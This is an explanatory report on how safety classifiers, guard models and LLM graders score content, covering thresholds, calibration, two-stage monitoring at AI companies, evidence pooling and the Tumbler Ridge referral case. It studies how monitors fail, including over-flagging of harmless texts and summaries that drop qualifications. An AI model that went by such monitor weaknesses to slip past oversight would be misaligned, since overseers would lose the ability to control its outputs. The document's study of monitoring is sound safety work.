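Operators who agree about what a message contains may still disagree about whether to allow it. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, give the example of X, which permits labelled adult content, and Reddit communities that don't. They built a test of 4,000 prompts and replies. Human annotators, with help from a language model, sorted these into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. A strict policy allows only benign content, a moderate policy also allows low severity, and a loose policy blocks only high and extreme severity.

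They then trained a guard model, FlexGuard, to output a severity score from 0 to 100. An operator chooses a policy by setting the threshold at 20, 40 or 60, or by tuning it on labelled examples. The table shows F1 scores for users' prompts.

| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, threshold tuned for each policy | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, with instructions for each policy | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
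| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| FlexGuard, threshold tuned for each policy | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, did almost as well as FlexGuard under the strict policy, but its F1 fell 16 points under the loose one. Tuning its threshold didn't prevent this, because its score measures whether a text is unsafe at all, and applying the loose policy requires a score that separates moderate harm from serious harm. Some of the drop comes from the test itself, because half of the texts count as unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter do under the loose one. F1 falls when fewer texts are unsafe, even if the guard's error rates stay the same. For example, a guard with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent under both policies would have an F1 of 0.84 under the strict policy and 0.76 under the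 loose one.

Ding and colleagues also found that a finer scale did little to help when its extra values carried no information. A version of the model trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels had an average F1 of 0.64 across the three policies. For another version, they turned the same labels into scores between 0 and 100 by drawing random numbers, mostly low for safe texts and mostly high for unsafe ones. That version averaged 0.65, and its worst-policy result was about 8 points lower than the first version's. The full method, which learned from another model's detailed severity ratings, averaged 0.82.

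A severity score is also not a probability. A text scoring 50 might be certain to do moderate harm, or it might have an even chance of doing extreme harm and otherwise be harmless. An operator applying the break-even rule needs both the probability and the severity. A message with a 5 percent chance of causing harm of severity 100 has an expected harm of 5, while one with a 90 percent chance of causing harm of severity 2 has an expected harm of 1.8. Reviewers who rank messages by probability will read the less important one first.

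### Scores with nothing in the middle

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which can make their scores much less useful. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8 percent of the scores from one such guard, which reads both text and images, were at 0 or 1. When Na allowed a false positive rate of only 1 percent, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

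Suppose that 3 percent of harmless texts get a score of exactly 1, along with most of the harmful ones. A threshold of 1 then gives a false positive rate of 3 percent, and no threshold can remove any of those false flags without also removing the true ones. A plausible cause of the extreme scores is that once a model has written several sentences arguing that a text is harmful, it is almost certain to write "unsafe" next, however doubtful the argument was. The score then reflects how well the verdict follows from the reasoning and leaves out any doubt about the reasoning itself.

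Running the guard several times and counting its verdicts could recover some of that doubt. In Na's test it would have recovered little, because new reasoning changed only 2.5 percent of the verdicts on text and 7.8 percent on images.

Na's guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score in a single pass without reasoning. It was slightly better at detecting harmful replies but worse at detecting harmful prompts, and its scores covered the middle of the range. When Na set aside the half of cases where ResponseGuard was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.2 percent to 5.5 percent on the rest. Na tested only one type of reasoning guard, on one family of benchmarks, so other reasoning guards may keep more usable scores.

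ResponseGuard can also check a reply after every sentence and stop it partway. At a threshold of 0.5, which Na chose to catch harm early, it stopped 95 percent of harmful replies before they finished, but also 28.5 percent of harmless ones. In traffic with one harmful reply per thousand, it would interrupt about 285,000 harmless replies in every million replies.

### Why a score is not yet a probability

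Scores between 0 and 1 look like probabilities, but a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that 90 percent of texts with that score are harmful. Researchers measure the mismatch with the *expected calibration error*. They group verdicts by the classifier's confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, for six small open models acting as moderators. They were tested on about 200 texts from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. Among the five that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, but it missed 54 percent of the harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless texts, and its calibration error was 0.03 on harmful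 texts but 0.73 on harmless ones. A good average can therefore hide very bad scores for one kind of text.

The models' stated confidence, from 1 to 10, was better calibrated than their token probabilities, even though it was coarser.

Dedicated guard models tend to be better calibrated. Lek and colleagues measured an average error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own guard, which compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe". Na reports 0.043 for ResponseGuard. The two new guards were tested on different sets of texts, so these figures don't establish which is better calibrated.

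A simple correction called *temperature scaling* often removes most of the overconfidence. It divides the log-odds of every score by the same number *T*, which developers fit to labelled examples. With *T* = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.5 stays the same. Hu found that this cut the calibration error of the six models to between a sixth and about a third of its original size, without changing which texts had the highest scores. The correction helps an operator who wants to set the threshold at a break-even probability, but it doesn't change any verdicts if the threshold stays at 0.5, because scores above 0.5 remain above it.

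The correction also depends on the mix of texts in the labelled examples. To turn their comparison into a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. Under that assumption, a score of 0.9 means the evidence favours "unsafe" by 9 to 1. If only one message in a thousand is harmful, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 1/999, and the probability of harm is about 0.9 percent. An operator who wants to block messages with more than a 2 percent chance of harm would then need a threshold of 0.953, not 0.02.

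The wording of the classifier's instructions can also change the score. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven vision-language models the same safety question in 15 wordings. The standard deviation of the scores for a single input averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and dataset, so a change of wording could easily change whether an input was flagged. The models also made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied most. Averaging the 15 scores gave better probabilities than the best single wording in 13 of 14 cases, but required 15 queries for each input.

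### Thresholds on new data

Operators often choose a threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can accept. They score a collection of harmless texts and put the threshold where, say, 5 percent of them would get a flag. The scores don't need to be calibrated, but the harmless texts in actual use must score similarly to those in the collection.

Weng and colleagues chose thresholds to give a 5 percent false positive rate on a set of images, then applied them to a different benchmark of images paired with questions. The average false positive rate was 5.4 to 6.0 percent on new images from the original benchmark, but 16.2 to 17.4 percent on the other benchmark. Calibrating the scores beforehand didn't help, since the two calibrated methods had false positive rates of 17.4 and 19.5 percent. The uncalibrated methods also caught more of the harmful inputs on the other benchmark, which suggests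 that both harmful and harmless inputs scored higher there.

Actual users' messages may differ from test data even more. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms on curated prompts produced 11.6 to 27.2 percent on prompts from real users, depending on the model. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that had raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies flagged 7.8 percent of new harmless replies from one model and 35.9 percent of those from another. Chance can't explain the increase, because a classifier with a true false alarm rate above about 1.5 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of raising none on 192 replies. The new replies came from different kinds of request and used different source formats.

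These gaps matter because false alarms already outnumber true ones when harm is rare. In the million-message example, raising the false positive rate from 1 to 3 percent would add almost 20,000 false flags and reduce the share of correct flags from 8 to 3 percent.

A threshold chosen on one dataset can work almost as well on another. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested scores for detecting factual errors. For the scores that judge individual claims, using a threshold from a different dataset lowered F1 by at most 0.028. Using a threshold from a different scoring method worked much worse. An operator who replaces a classifier with a newer version should therefore choose the threshold again, even if both versions give scores from 0 to 1.

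### When "safe" and "unsafe" fail differently

A safety classifier can err by letting harmful content through as "safe" or by blocking harmless content as "unsafe". In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) argue that a system for estimating errors should treat these two errors separately. They trained small probes on the internal activations of three safety classifiers to predict whether each verdict violated the operator's policy. One version used a single probe for all verdicts, and the other used separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts.

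Separate probes gave better agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons, which covered three classifiers, two datasets and ten random splits. The average gains ranged from about 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. This is expected because signs of danger in a text make a "safe" verdict less trustworthy and an "unsafe" verdict more so, and it is hard to use the same evidence in both directions with a single simple rule.

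Sandoval and Topcu then reversed any verdict that was probably wrong. This caught between 29 and 81 percent of the unsafe texts that the classifiers had missed, but in some cases it also increased the share of harmless texts that were blocked, by up to 7 percentage points. The gains were measured against a language model's application of a policy rather than human judgement, though the model mostly agreed with human labels.

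The default rule is to reverse a verdict if its probability of being correct is below one half. This is right only if missing a harmful text is exactly as bad as blocking a harmless one. If it is 20 times as bad, the system should reverse a "safe" verdict when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 4.8 percent, and an "unsafe" verdict only when that chance exceeds 95.2 percent.

### A third label

Adding a label between "safe" and "unsafe" preserves a little more of the score. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and an operator can choose whether to treat such texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In test results that Wang and Li compiled, the better mode depended on the dataset. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the 8B version's F1 was 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, it was 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. The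 people who labelled the two datasets evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places, so a guard with only two labels could not have matched both.

Wang and Li, whose product competes with Qwen3Guard, object that "controversial" is still a single category that operators must accept or reject as a whole. They also argue that Qwen3Guard's output format gives operators no score to adjust. However, Ding and colleagues extracted a score from its answer tokens and tuned the threshold for each policy, although the results under the loose policy were poor.

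A middle label can mean that the classifier is unsure, that the harm is moderate, or that people disagree about the rules. Tasawong and colleagues used the middle label "sensitive" for texts on which their four annotators had no clear majority. Criticism of Thailand's royal family, for example, seemed safe to some annotators and unsafe to others. The researchers expected guard models to give such texts middling scores, but the three models they examined often scored them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. An operator who sends only middling scores to human reviewers would therefore miss many cases on which people disagree.

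The right response also depends on which of these the label means. More context may resolve a classifier's uncertainty, but only whoever sets the policy can settle a disagreement about the rules.

### Different actions for different scores

Several thresholds can also trigger several actions. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, built such a system for e-mail, where the harmful class was phishing and spam. The system first compares each new e-mail with a reference set of *n* e-mails known to be legitimate:

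*p* = (1 + number of reference e-mails with an equal or higher score) / (*n* + 1).

With 2,000 reference e-mails, of which nine score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 10/2001, or just under 0.005. The value of *p* then determines the action:

- above 0.10, the e-mail goes through
- above 0.01 and up to 0.10, an analyst reviews it
- above 0.005 and up to 0.01, a specialist reviews it
- at 0.005 or below, the system blocks it in a way that staff can reverse

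This method, a form of *conformal prediction*, guarantees that on average no more than 1 percent of legitimate e-mails will have a *p* of 0.01 or lower. The guarantee holds however the scores are distributed, as long as new legitimate e-mails come from the same source as the reference set. When Bista and colleagues took the reference e-mails from one collection and tested on another, one classifier's false positive rate rose to 2.1 percent, about twice the limit.

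Bista and colleagues compared three classifiers. BERT, a small language model that they had trained on e-mails from the same collections, produced 1,176 different scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they simply asked for a probability of phishing, produced only 11 and 10. Subtracting their published detection rates at each limit gives the share of harmful e-mails that would receive each action:

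| Action | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 99.2% | 72.9% | 56.4% |
| Specialist review | 0.3% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Analyst review | 0.5% | 9.5% | 38.9% |
| Let through | 0% | 3.0% | 4.7% |

GPT-4o gives so many e-mails the same score that none has a *p* between 0.005 and 0.01, so the specialist has nothing to do and only three of the four actions are used. BERT's advantage in the other rows probably owes a lot to its training on similar e-mails as well as to its finer scores.

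Coarse scores also limit the choice of threshold. Bista and colleagues set an ordinary threshold for Claude, aiming for 1 percent false positives on a separate sample. On new e-mails, it gave 4 percent false positives and caught 93.8 percent of the harmful ones. The conformal method moved the threshold up to the next available score, which gave 0.8 percent false positives and caught 87.5 percent. No threshold between the two was possible with Claude's scores. Temperature scaling made no difference, because it changes the 11 score values but not their number or order. For GPT-4o, switching from the ordinary threshold to the conformal one cut the detection rate from 88.7 to 56.4 percent, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to use.

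Averaging scores from several runs produces finer scores. With some randomness in its answers, a single run of GPT-4o gave 33 different scores and caught only 28.5 percent of harmful e-mails at a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. The average of three runs gave 105 different scores and caught 73.2 percent at almost the same false positive rate. Breaking ties at random instead caught 80 percent with about 1.1 percent false positives. But 17 percent of the decisions then depended on the random number, so two e-mails with the same score could be treated differently, and staff could not justify the difference.

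The value of *p* measures how unusual an e-mail's score would be if the e-mail were legitimate, which is easy to mistake for the probability that it is legitimate. BERT blocked 99.2 percent of harmful e-mails and 0.3 percent of legitimate ones. If one e-mail in a thousand were harmful, it would block about 990 harmful and 3,000 legitimate e-mails in every million. Three-quarters of the blocked e-mails would then be legitimate, which is a good reason to make the blocking reversible.

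### Two-stage systems at Anthropic and OpenAI

Leading AI companies also vary the action they take, mainly by using one classifier to select texts for a better one to examine. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety, says the company scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time "if they cross safety boundaries". Separate systems look for patterns across conversations. According to a summary of the card by NeuralTrust, a security company, a fast classifier first selects conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then assesses them. Other classifiers read the model's activations as it writes. If they detect likely harm, the system pauses the reply while a further check determines whether to block it.

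Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to protect against requests for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that uses little compute monitors Claude's activations in every conversation and sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate set of classifiers. Anthropic says the probe can produce more false positives because its flags lead to a closer look rather than a refusal. Under the break-even rule, the first threshold should be lower because a needless second look does much less harm than a needless refusal.

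Two stages can work much better than one. Suppose the first stage has a low threshold and flags 98 percent of harmful messages and 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, it sends 980 harmful and 99,900 harmless messages to the second stage. If the second stage flags 95 percent of the harmful messages it receives and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, the system blocks 931 harmful and about 500 harmless messages. The single classifier in the earlier example caught fewer harmful messages and flagged 9,990 harmless ones. This assumes that the second stage is just as accurate on messages the first misclassified, which is less likely if both rely on the same clues. Anthropic found that its probe and its external classifiers complement each other.

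In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries, 87 percent fewer than the company's earlier classifiers did. Anthropic doesn't say in the post where it set either threshold or how many harmful queries the system stopped that month, so outsiders can't work out what share of its refusals were correct.

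## What is lost when verdicts are combined or passed on

One message is rarely enough to tell whether someone intends harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message may seem harmless on its own, while a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations is more worrying. To find such a pattern, a system has to add up weak evidence from many messages. If it first turns each message into a yes-or-no flag, it discards most of that evidence before adding it up.

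### Adding up weak evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is the probability of seeing it if someone intends harm, divided by the probability of seeing it if they don't. If half of the people planning violence ask a certain kind of question, and a tenth of everyone else do, the question has a likelihood ratio of 5. By Bayes' rule, seeing the signal multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio. When several signals are independent, their ratios *r* all multiply:

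odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

Suppose the odds that a user intends harm start at 1 to 1,000, and there are five independent signals of harmful intent, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds rise to 1 to 200 after the first signal, 1 to 40 after the second, 1 to 8 after the third, 5 to 8 after the fourth and about 3 to 1 after the fifth, which is a probability of 76 percent. Each signal adds the same amount, the logarithm of 5, to the log-odds, which is why combining signals this way is called summing evidence.

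Suppose each signal raises a flag only if its ratio is at least 20. None of the five does, so a reviewer who receives only flags has nothing to review.

Someone who reasoned perfectly but saw only the flags would even conclude that this user is safer than average. If 20 percent of people who intend harm, and 1 percent of everyone else, would trigger any given flag, each absent flag multiplies the odds of harmful intent by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. Five absent flags lower the odds from 1:1,000 to about 1:2,900, while the full evidence puts them at 3:1.

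### Rules for combining flags

Organisations that receive several flags usually act on any one of them, on a majority, or only when all of them agree. To compare these rules with summed evidence, suppose that five independent detectors each find one of three things:

| Signal | People who intend harm | Everyone else | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (raises a flag) | 20% | 1% | 20 |
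| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Weak or absent | 30% | 89% | 0.34 |

The next table applies each rule to 1,000 people who intend harm and 1,000,000 who don't. Each flag rule except the last is followed by a summed-evidence rule with about as many false alarms or fewer.

| Rule | Harmful users found | Harmless users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 672 | 49,010 |
| Combined ratio of at least 50 | 724 | 3,289 |
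| At least two flags | 263 | 980 |
| Combined ratio of at least 200 | 589 | 913 |
| A majority of flags | 58 | 10 |
| Combined ratio of at least 10,000 | 163 | 8 |
| All five flags | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

Summing the evidence finds more harmful users than acting on any single flag, with about one-fifteenth of the false alarms. It finds nearly three times as many harmful users as the majority rule. Requiring all five flags finds almost nobody, because even people who intend harm rarely give five strong signals.

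If missing a harmful user is 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the break-even point for flagging a user is 1 to 20 odds that the user is harmful, which corresponds to a combined ratio of 50. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20, the errors from flagging users above that ratio add up to about 8,800. The best rule based on flag counts, which requires at least two flags, gives a total of about 15,700.

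Much of that gap comes from the threshold at which each detector flags. If each detector also flagged moderate signals, and the operator required four flags out of five, the system would find 528 harmful users and flag 668 harmless ones, at a cost of about 10,100. That closes about four-fifths of the gap with only yes-or-no signals. A threshold that suits blocking a single message is usually too high for collecting evidence, so an operator limited to flags can do fairly well by setting low thresholds and counting the flags.

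Acting on any single flag does make sense when the detectors look for different dangers. If one detector finds strong signs of bomb-making, the lack of a flag from a fraud detector is no reason to discount them.

### When signals are not independent

Multiplying the ratios exaggerates the evidence if the signals have a common cause. In the extreme case, five classifiers trained on the same examples all react to the same sentence in the same way. Their combined ratio is then just 5, and the odds of harm are 1 to 200 instead of 3 to 1. In a milder case, each signal after the first is twice as probable with harm as without it, given the signals before it. The combined ratio is then 5 × 2⁴ = 80, and the probability of harm is about 7 percent.

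An innocent explanation for all the signals is even more damaging. If the signals were independent, 3.1 percent of harmful users and 0.001 percent of harmless ones would produce all five. But suppose one harmless user in a thousand is writing a crime novel and produces all five by asking about weapons, police response times and similar topics. This hardly changes how often each signal appears among harmless users, so checking the detectors one at a time would not reveal the problem. But about 0.1 percent of harmless users now produce all five signals, so the combined ratio falls from 3,125 to 31, and the probability that a user with all five is harmful falls from 76 to 3 percent.

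The remedy is to estimate the ratio for combinations of signals directly from labelled cases, but those cases are scarce when harm is rare. An operator who knew of 100 harmful users would expect only about three to show this combination. So it is safer to treat a large combined ratio as a reason for a closer look than to rely on the 76 percent figure.

Dependence is also a problem for flags, because a majority rule counts agreement among three similar classifiers as three independent votes. An operator cannot simply multiply the odds implied by five calibrated scores either, because each score already includes the base rate and the product would count it five times.

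### Graders that report only their favourite score

A language model can also grade other models' answers in tests or during training. A grader that uses a scale from 1 to 9 computes a probability for every score, but software usually keeps only the most probable one. Suppose a grader gives one answer a 40 percent chance of deserving 7, a 35 percent chance of deserving 8 and a 25 percent chance of deserving 9. It gives another answer a 40 percent chance of deserving 7, a 35 percent chance of deserving 6 and a 25 percent chance of deserving 5. Both answers are recorded as 7, although their mean scores are 7.85 and 6.15.

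In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared using a grader's most probable score with using the mean of its score distribution. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models. Each model had to pick which of two responses people had labelled as better, and a tie earned half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, was 84 percent with the most probable score and 88 percent with the mean. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72 and 79 percent.

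Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17 percent of the pairs. On those pairs the mean was 72 percent accurate, 22 points better than the 50 percent credit given for a tie. That adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy, close to the 4 points observed. Keeping only the most probable score discarded the information about slight preferences that the probabilities contained.

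A longer scale doesn't recover this information if software still keeps only the most probable score. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's ties rose from 17 to 20 percent, although Llama's fell from 35 to 24. This fits Dai and Wang's finding that models use only a few of the numbers on a long confidence scale.

Asking the grader to reason before scoring also narrowed the spread of its probabilities, much as it did with the safety guard that gave almost every text a 0 or a 1. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 10.3 to 3.9 percent of the scale's length. When graders scored responses and software took the mean, leaving out the reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. But reasoning usually helped when the grader had to name the better response instead of scoring both, and without it Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy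 on another benchmark fell from 75 to 33 percent. These models date from 2024, and current graders may lose less by reasoning first.

A system that combines several judgments can lose information if it turns each one into a verdict first. Graders often favour whichever response comes first, so developers ask twice and swap the order. If the grader gives response A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the two verdicts cancel out. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 0.65, so A still wins.

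Even the mean score can hide a small chance that a reply is very bad, which matters for safety. A reply with a 95 percent chance of deserving 9 and a 5 percent chance of deserving 1 has a mean of 8.6, higher than that of a reply certain to deserve 8. Someone guarding against disasters would also want the probability of the lowest scores.

### Summaries that drop the qualifications

Models increasingly receive text from other models, and the text may be a summary. The reader of a summary can't weigh a qualification that the summariser left out.

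Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding sound broader than the original did:

- dropping a quantity, so that a result about 75 percent of patients becomes a result about "patients"
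- moving from the past tense, which describes what happened in a study, to the present tense, which suggests that it holds generally
- turning a finding into a recommendation

The most common change was dropping a quantity, which coarsens the claim. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the originals, depending on the model and prompt. Claude models did best, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. In a separate comparison of medical article summaries, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts.

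ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts had broad conclusions more often when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Of 100 abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries written with a simple prompt and 80 of those written with the accuracy prompt. Reducing randomness in the choice of tokens helped, and at the lowest setting the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower than at a typical setting.

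A broader claim may still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence would have supported it. They judged summaries against the original text, which is reasonable when a user has asked only for a summary. They also measured only the scope of claims, not hedges such as "probably". The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, though newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones.

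Small losses of hedging add up when text passes through several models. If a hedge has a 90 percent chance of surviving each handover, it has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five. If the chance per handover is 80 percent, that falls to 33 percent. The last reader cannot tell whether a claim was always firm or lost its hedge along the way.

### Doubt inherited from earlier steps

The same thing happens inside an *agent*, a model that works through a task in a series of steps. Suppose a task takes five steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the result. The result is right 59 percent of the time. But if only the answer is passed on from each step, the model treats the earlier answers as certain at the last step and reports 90 percent confidence in the result.

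Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty at each step into a part that belongs to the step and a part it inherits. In their terms, the entropy of a decision *yₜ* is

*H*(*yₜ*) = *H*(*yₜ* | earlier decisions) + *I*(*yₜ*; earlier decisions).

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second, the *mutual information*, is the uncertainty that arises because the agent could have made those decisions differently. Suppose an agent looks up a price in one of two files, chosen with equal probability. Each file lists a different price, and the agent is certain to copy the one it finds. Given the file, the price has an entropy of 0, so a method that examines only the last step measures no uncertainty. The full entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and all of it comes from the choice of file.

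Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean following every path the agent might have taken, and the number of paths grows rapidly with each step. UProp samples several possible decisions at each step, follows one of them, and estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives differ. On operating-system tasks and questions that require several searches, UProp separated right from wrong results 2.3 to 11 percent better than methods designed for single answers.

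The method needs the alternatives the agent considered and rejected, so it can't work on a chain that passes along only the chosen text. Like other measures based on agreement, it also misses consistent mistakes, such as always opening the same wrong file.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack killed eight people, including an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

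O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They decided that the user had broken the rules, and OpenAI closed the account. But they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a police referral, so OpenAI told nobody. After the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that the attacker had used a second account.

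The decision was evidently difficult. OpenAI confirmed that its staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some employees urged the company to alert the police.

O'Leary's letter also says that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The letter implies, but doesn't state, that the old criteria required all three details. If so, they worked like an "all flags" rule. The company also promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

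British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, The Canadian Press, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Families of the victims had filed seven suits in April.

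No public record shows what scores, if any, OpenAI's systems gave the account. In their suits, the families say only that OpenAI flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026), which is a category, not a probability. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The case illustrates how an organisation can apply two separate yes-or-no standards to the same evidence, and so ban an account without warning anyone else. It doesn't prove that a score would have changed the outcome. Human reviewers assessed the account, so they had more to go on than a flag, and the change that OpenAI says would now lead to a referral is to the standard, not to the precision of the measurement.

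The case also shows how evidence can be divided between organisations. CP24 reported that the police had met the attacker several times before the shooting and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. OpenAI presumably didn't know this, and the police didn't know about the chats. Combining the two might have made the danger clearer. But the police were already aware of her, so calling them might have changed nothing.

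### Why the standard for calling the police should be high

Even for a mass shooting, the break-even rule does not require a referral on the slightest suspicion, because it counts only the harm that a referral would prevent. Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless referral, and a referral prevents one planned attack in ten. The break-even probability is then 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent. Of every 100 people referred at exactly that threshold, 99 would receive police attention for an attack they were never going to commit.

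O'Leary says that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. If a service with 300 million users ran the detectors from the earlier example and referred everyone with a combined ratio of at least 50 to the police, it would refer about a million harmless people. The real share of users planning violence is surely far below the 1 in 1,000 assumed in that example, so an even smaller fraction of the referrals would be correct. Police could not investigate them all, and the serious cases would be harder to find. People who write about violent thoughts to get help might also stop if they expected a visit from the police.

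OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says these are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new referral standard is too strict or too loose.

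Rijo describes one of the cases OpenAI pointed to, in which a farmer in Brazil was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what his client had typed, so investigators may have had to judge the conversation without ChatGPT's replies.

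## What oversight tools should record and show

A system can record every score and still show most people only an instruction such as "check this dose". The right display depends on whether the user has to act now, work through a queue of cases or find out later whether the system worked.

Someone who has to act now, such as a pharmacist reading a model's answer, needs only the information that could change the decision. If the right action is the same at every probability the model might report, an instruction is enough. Otherwise, the pharmacist needs a calibrated probability, shown before any hedge, and the reason for the doubt.

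Reviewers need to know both the probability and the severity of harm to decide which case to open first. A suggested category and reason also speed up their work. When Ding and colleagues built their moderation test, annotators labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch and about 90 with suggestions from a language model. They agreed with the model on only 70 percent of the prompts and 63 percent of the replies, so they didn't simply accept its suggestions, but some wrong ones may still have influenced them. A review tool could measure this influence by hiding its suggestions on a random sample of cases.

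An auditor who checks months later whether the system worked needs records of the messages it passed as well as those it blocked. The records also have to make sense after the company has changed its classifier, threshold or policy.

### An example record

Suppose a classifier blocks a message asking how to open a pharmacy's drug cabinet without the key. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What staff can learn from it |
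|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.62 | How close the case was to the threshold |
| Threshold and classifier version | 0.60, version 4.2 | Which rule applied that day |
| Calibration data and assumed base rate | 5,000 labelled messages, half of them harmful; 1 in 50 assumed harmful in real traffic | What probability the score stands for |
| Category and reason | Theft; asks how to get past a lock | Whether the classifier reacted to the right thing |
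| Source of the doubt | Facts: who is asking | Whether to seek more context or a clearer policy |
| Action | Blocked without human review | What happened to the user |
| Outcome | Appeal upheld; the user manages the pharmacy | Whether the block was a mistake |
| Reason for inclusion in the audit | Flagged | How much weight the case gets in estimates of error rates |

If only one real message in 50 is harmful, a score of 0.62 means about a 3.2 percent chance of harm, not 62 percent. Half of the calibration messages were harmful, so a calibrated score of 0.62 means that the evidence favours harm by 0.62 to 0.38, or 1.63 to 1. Multiplying that by the real prior odds of 1 to 49 gives odds of 1.63 to 49, or about 3.2 percent. If, as before, missing a harmful message is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile only above 4.8 percent, which corresponds to a score of 0.71,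 so the software should have let this message through.

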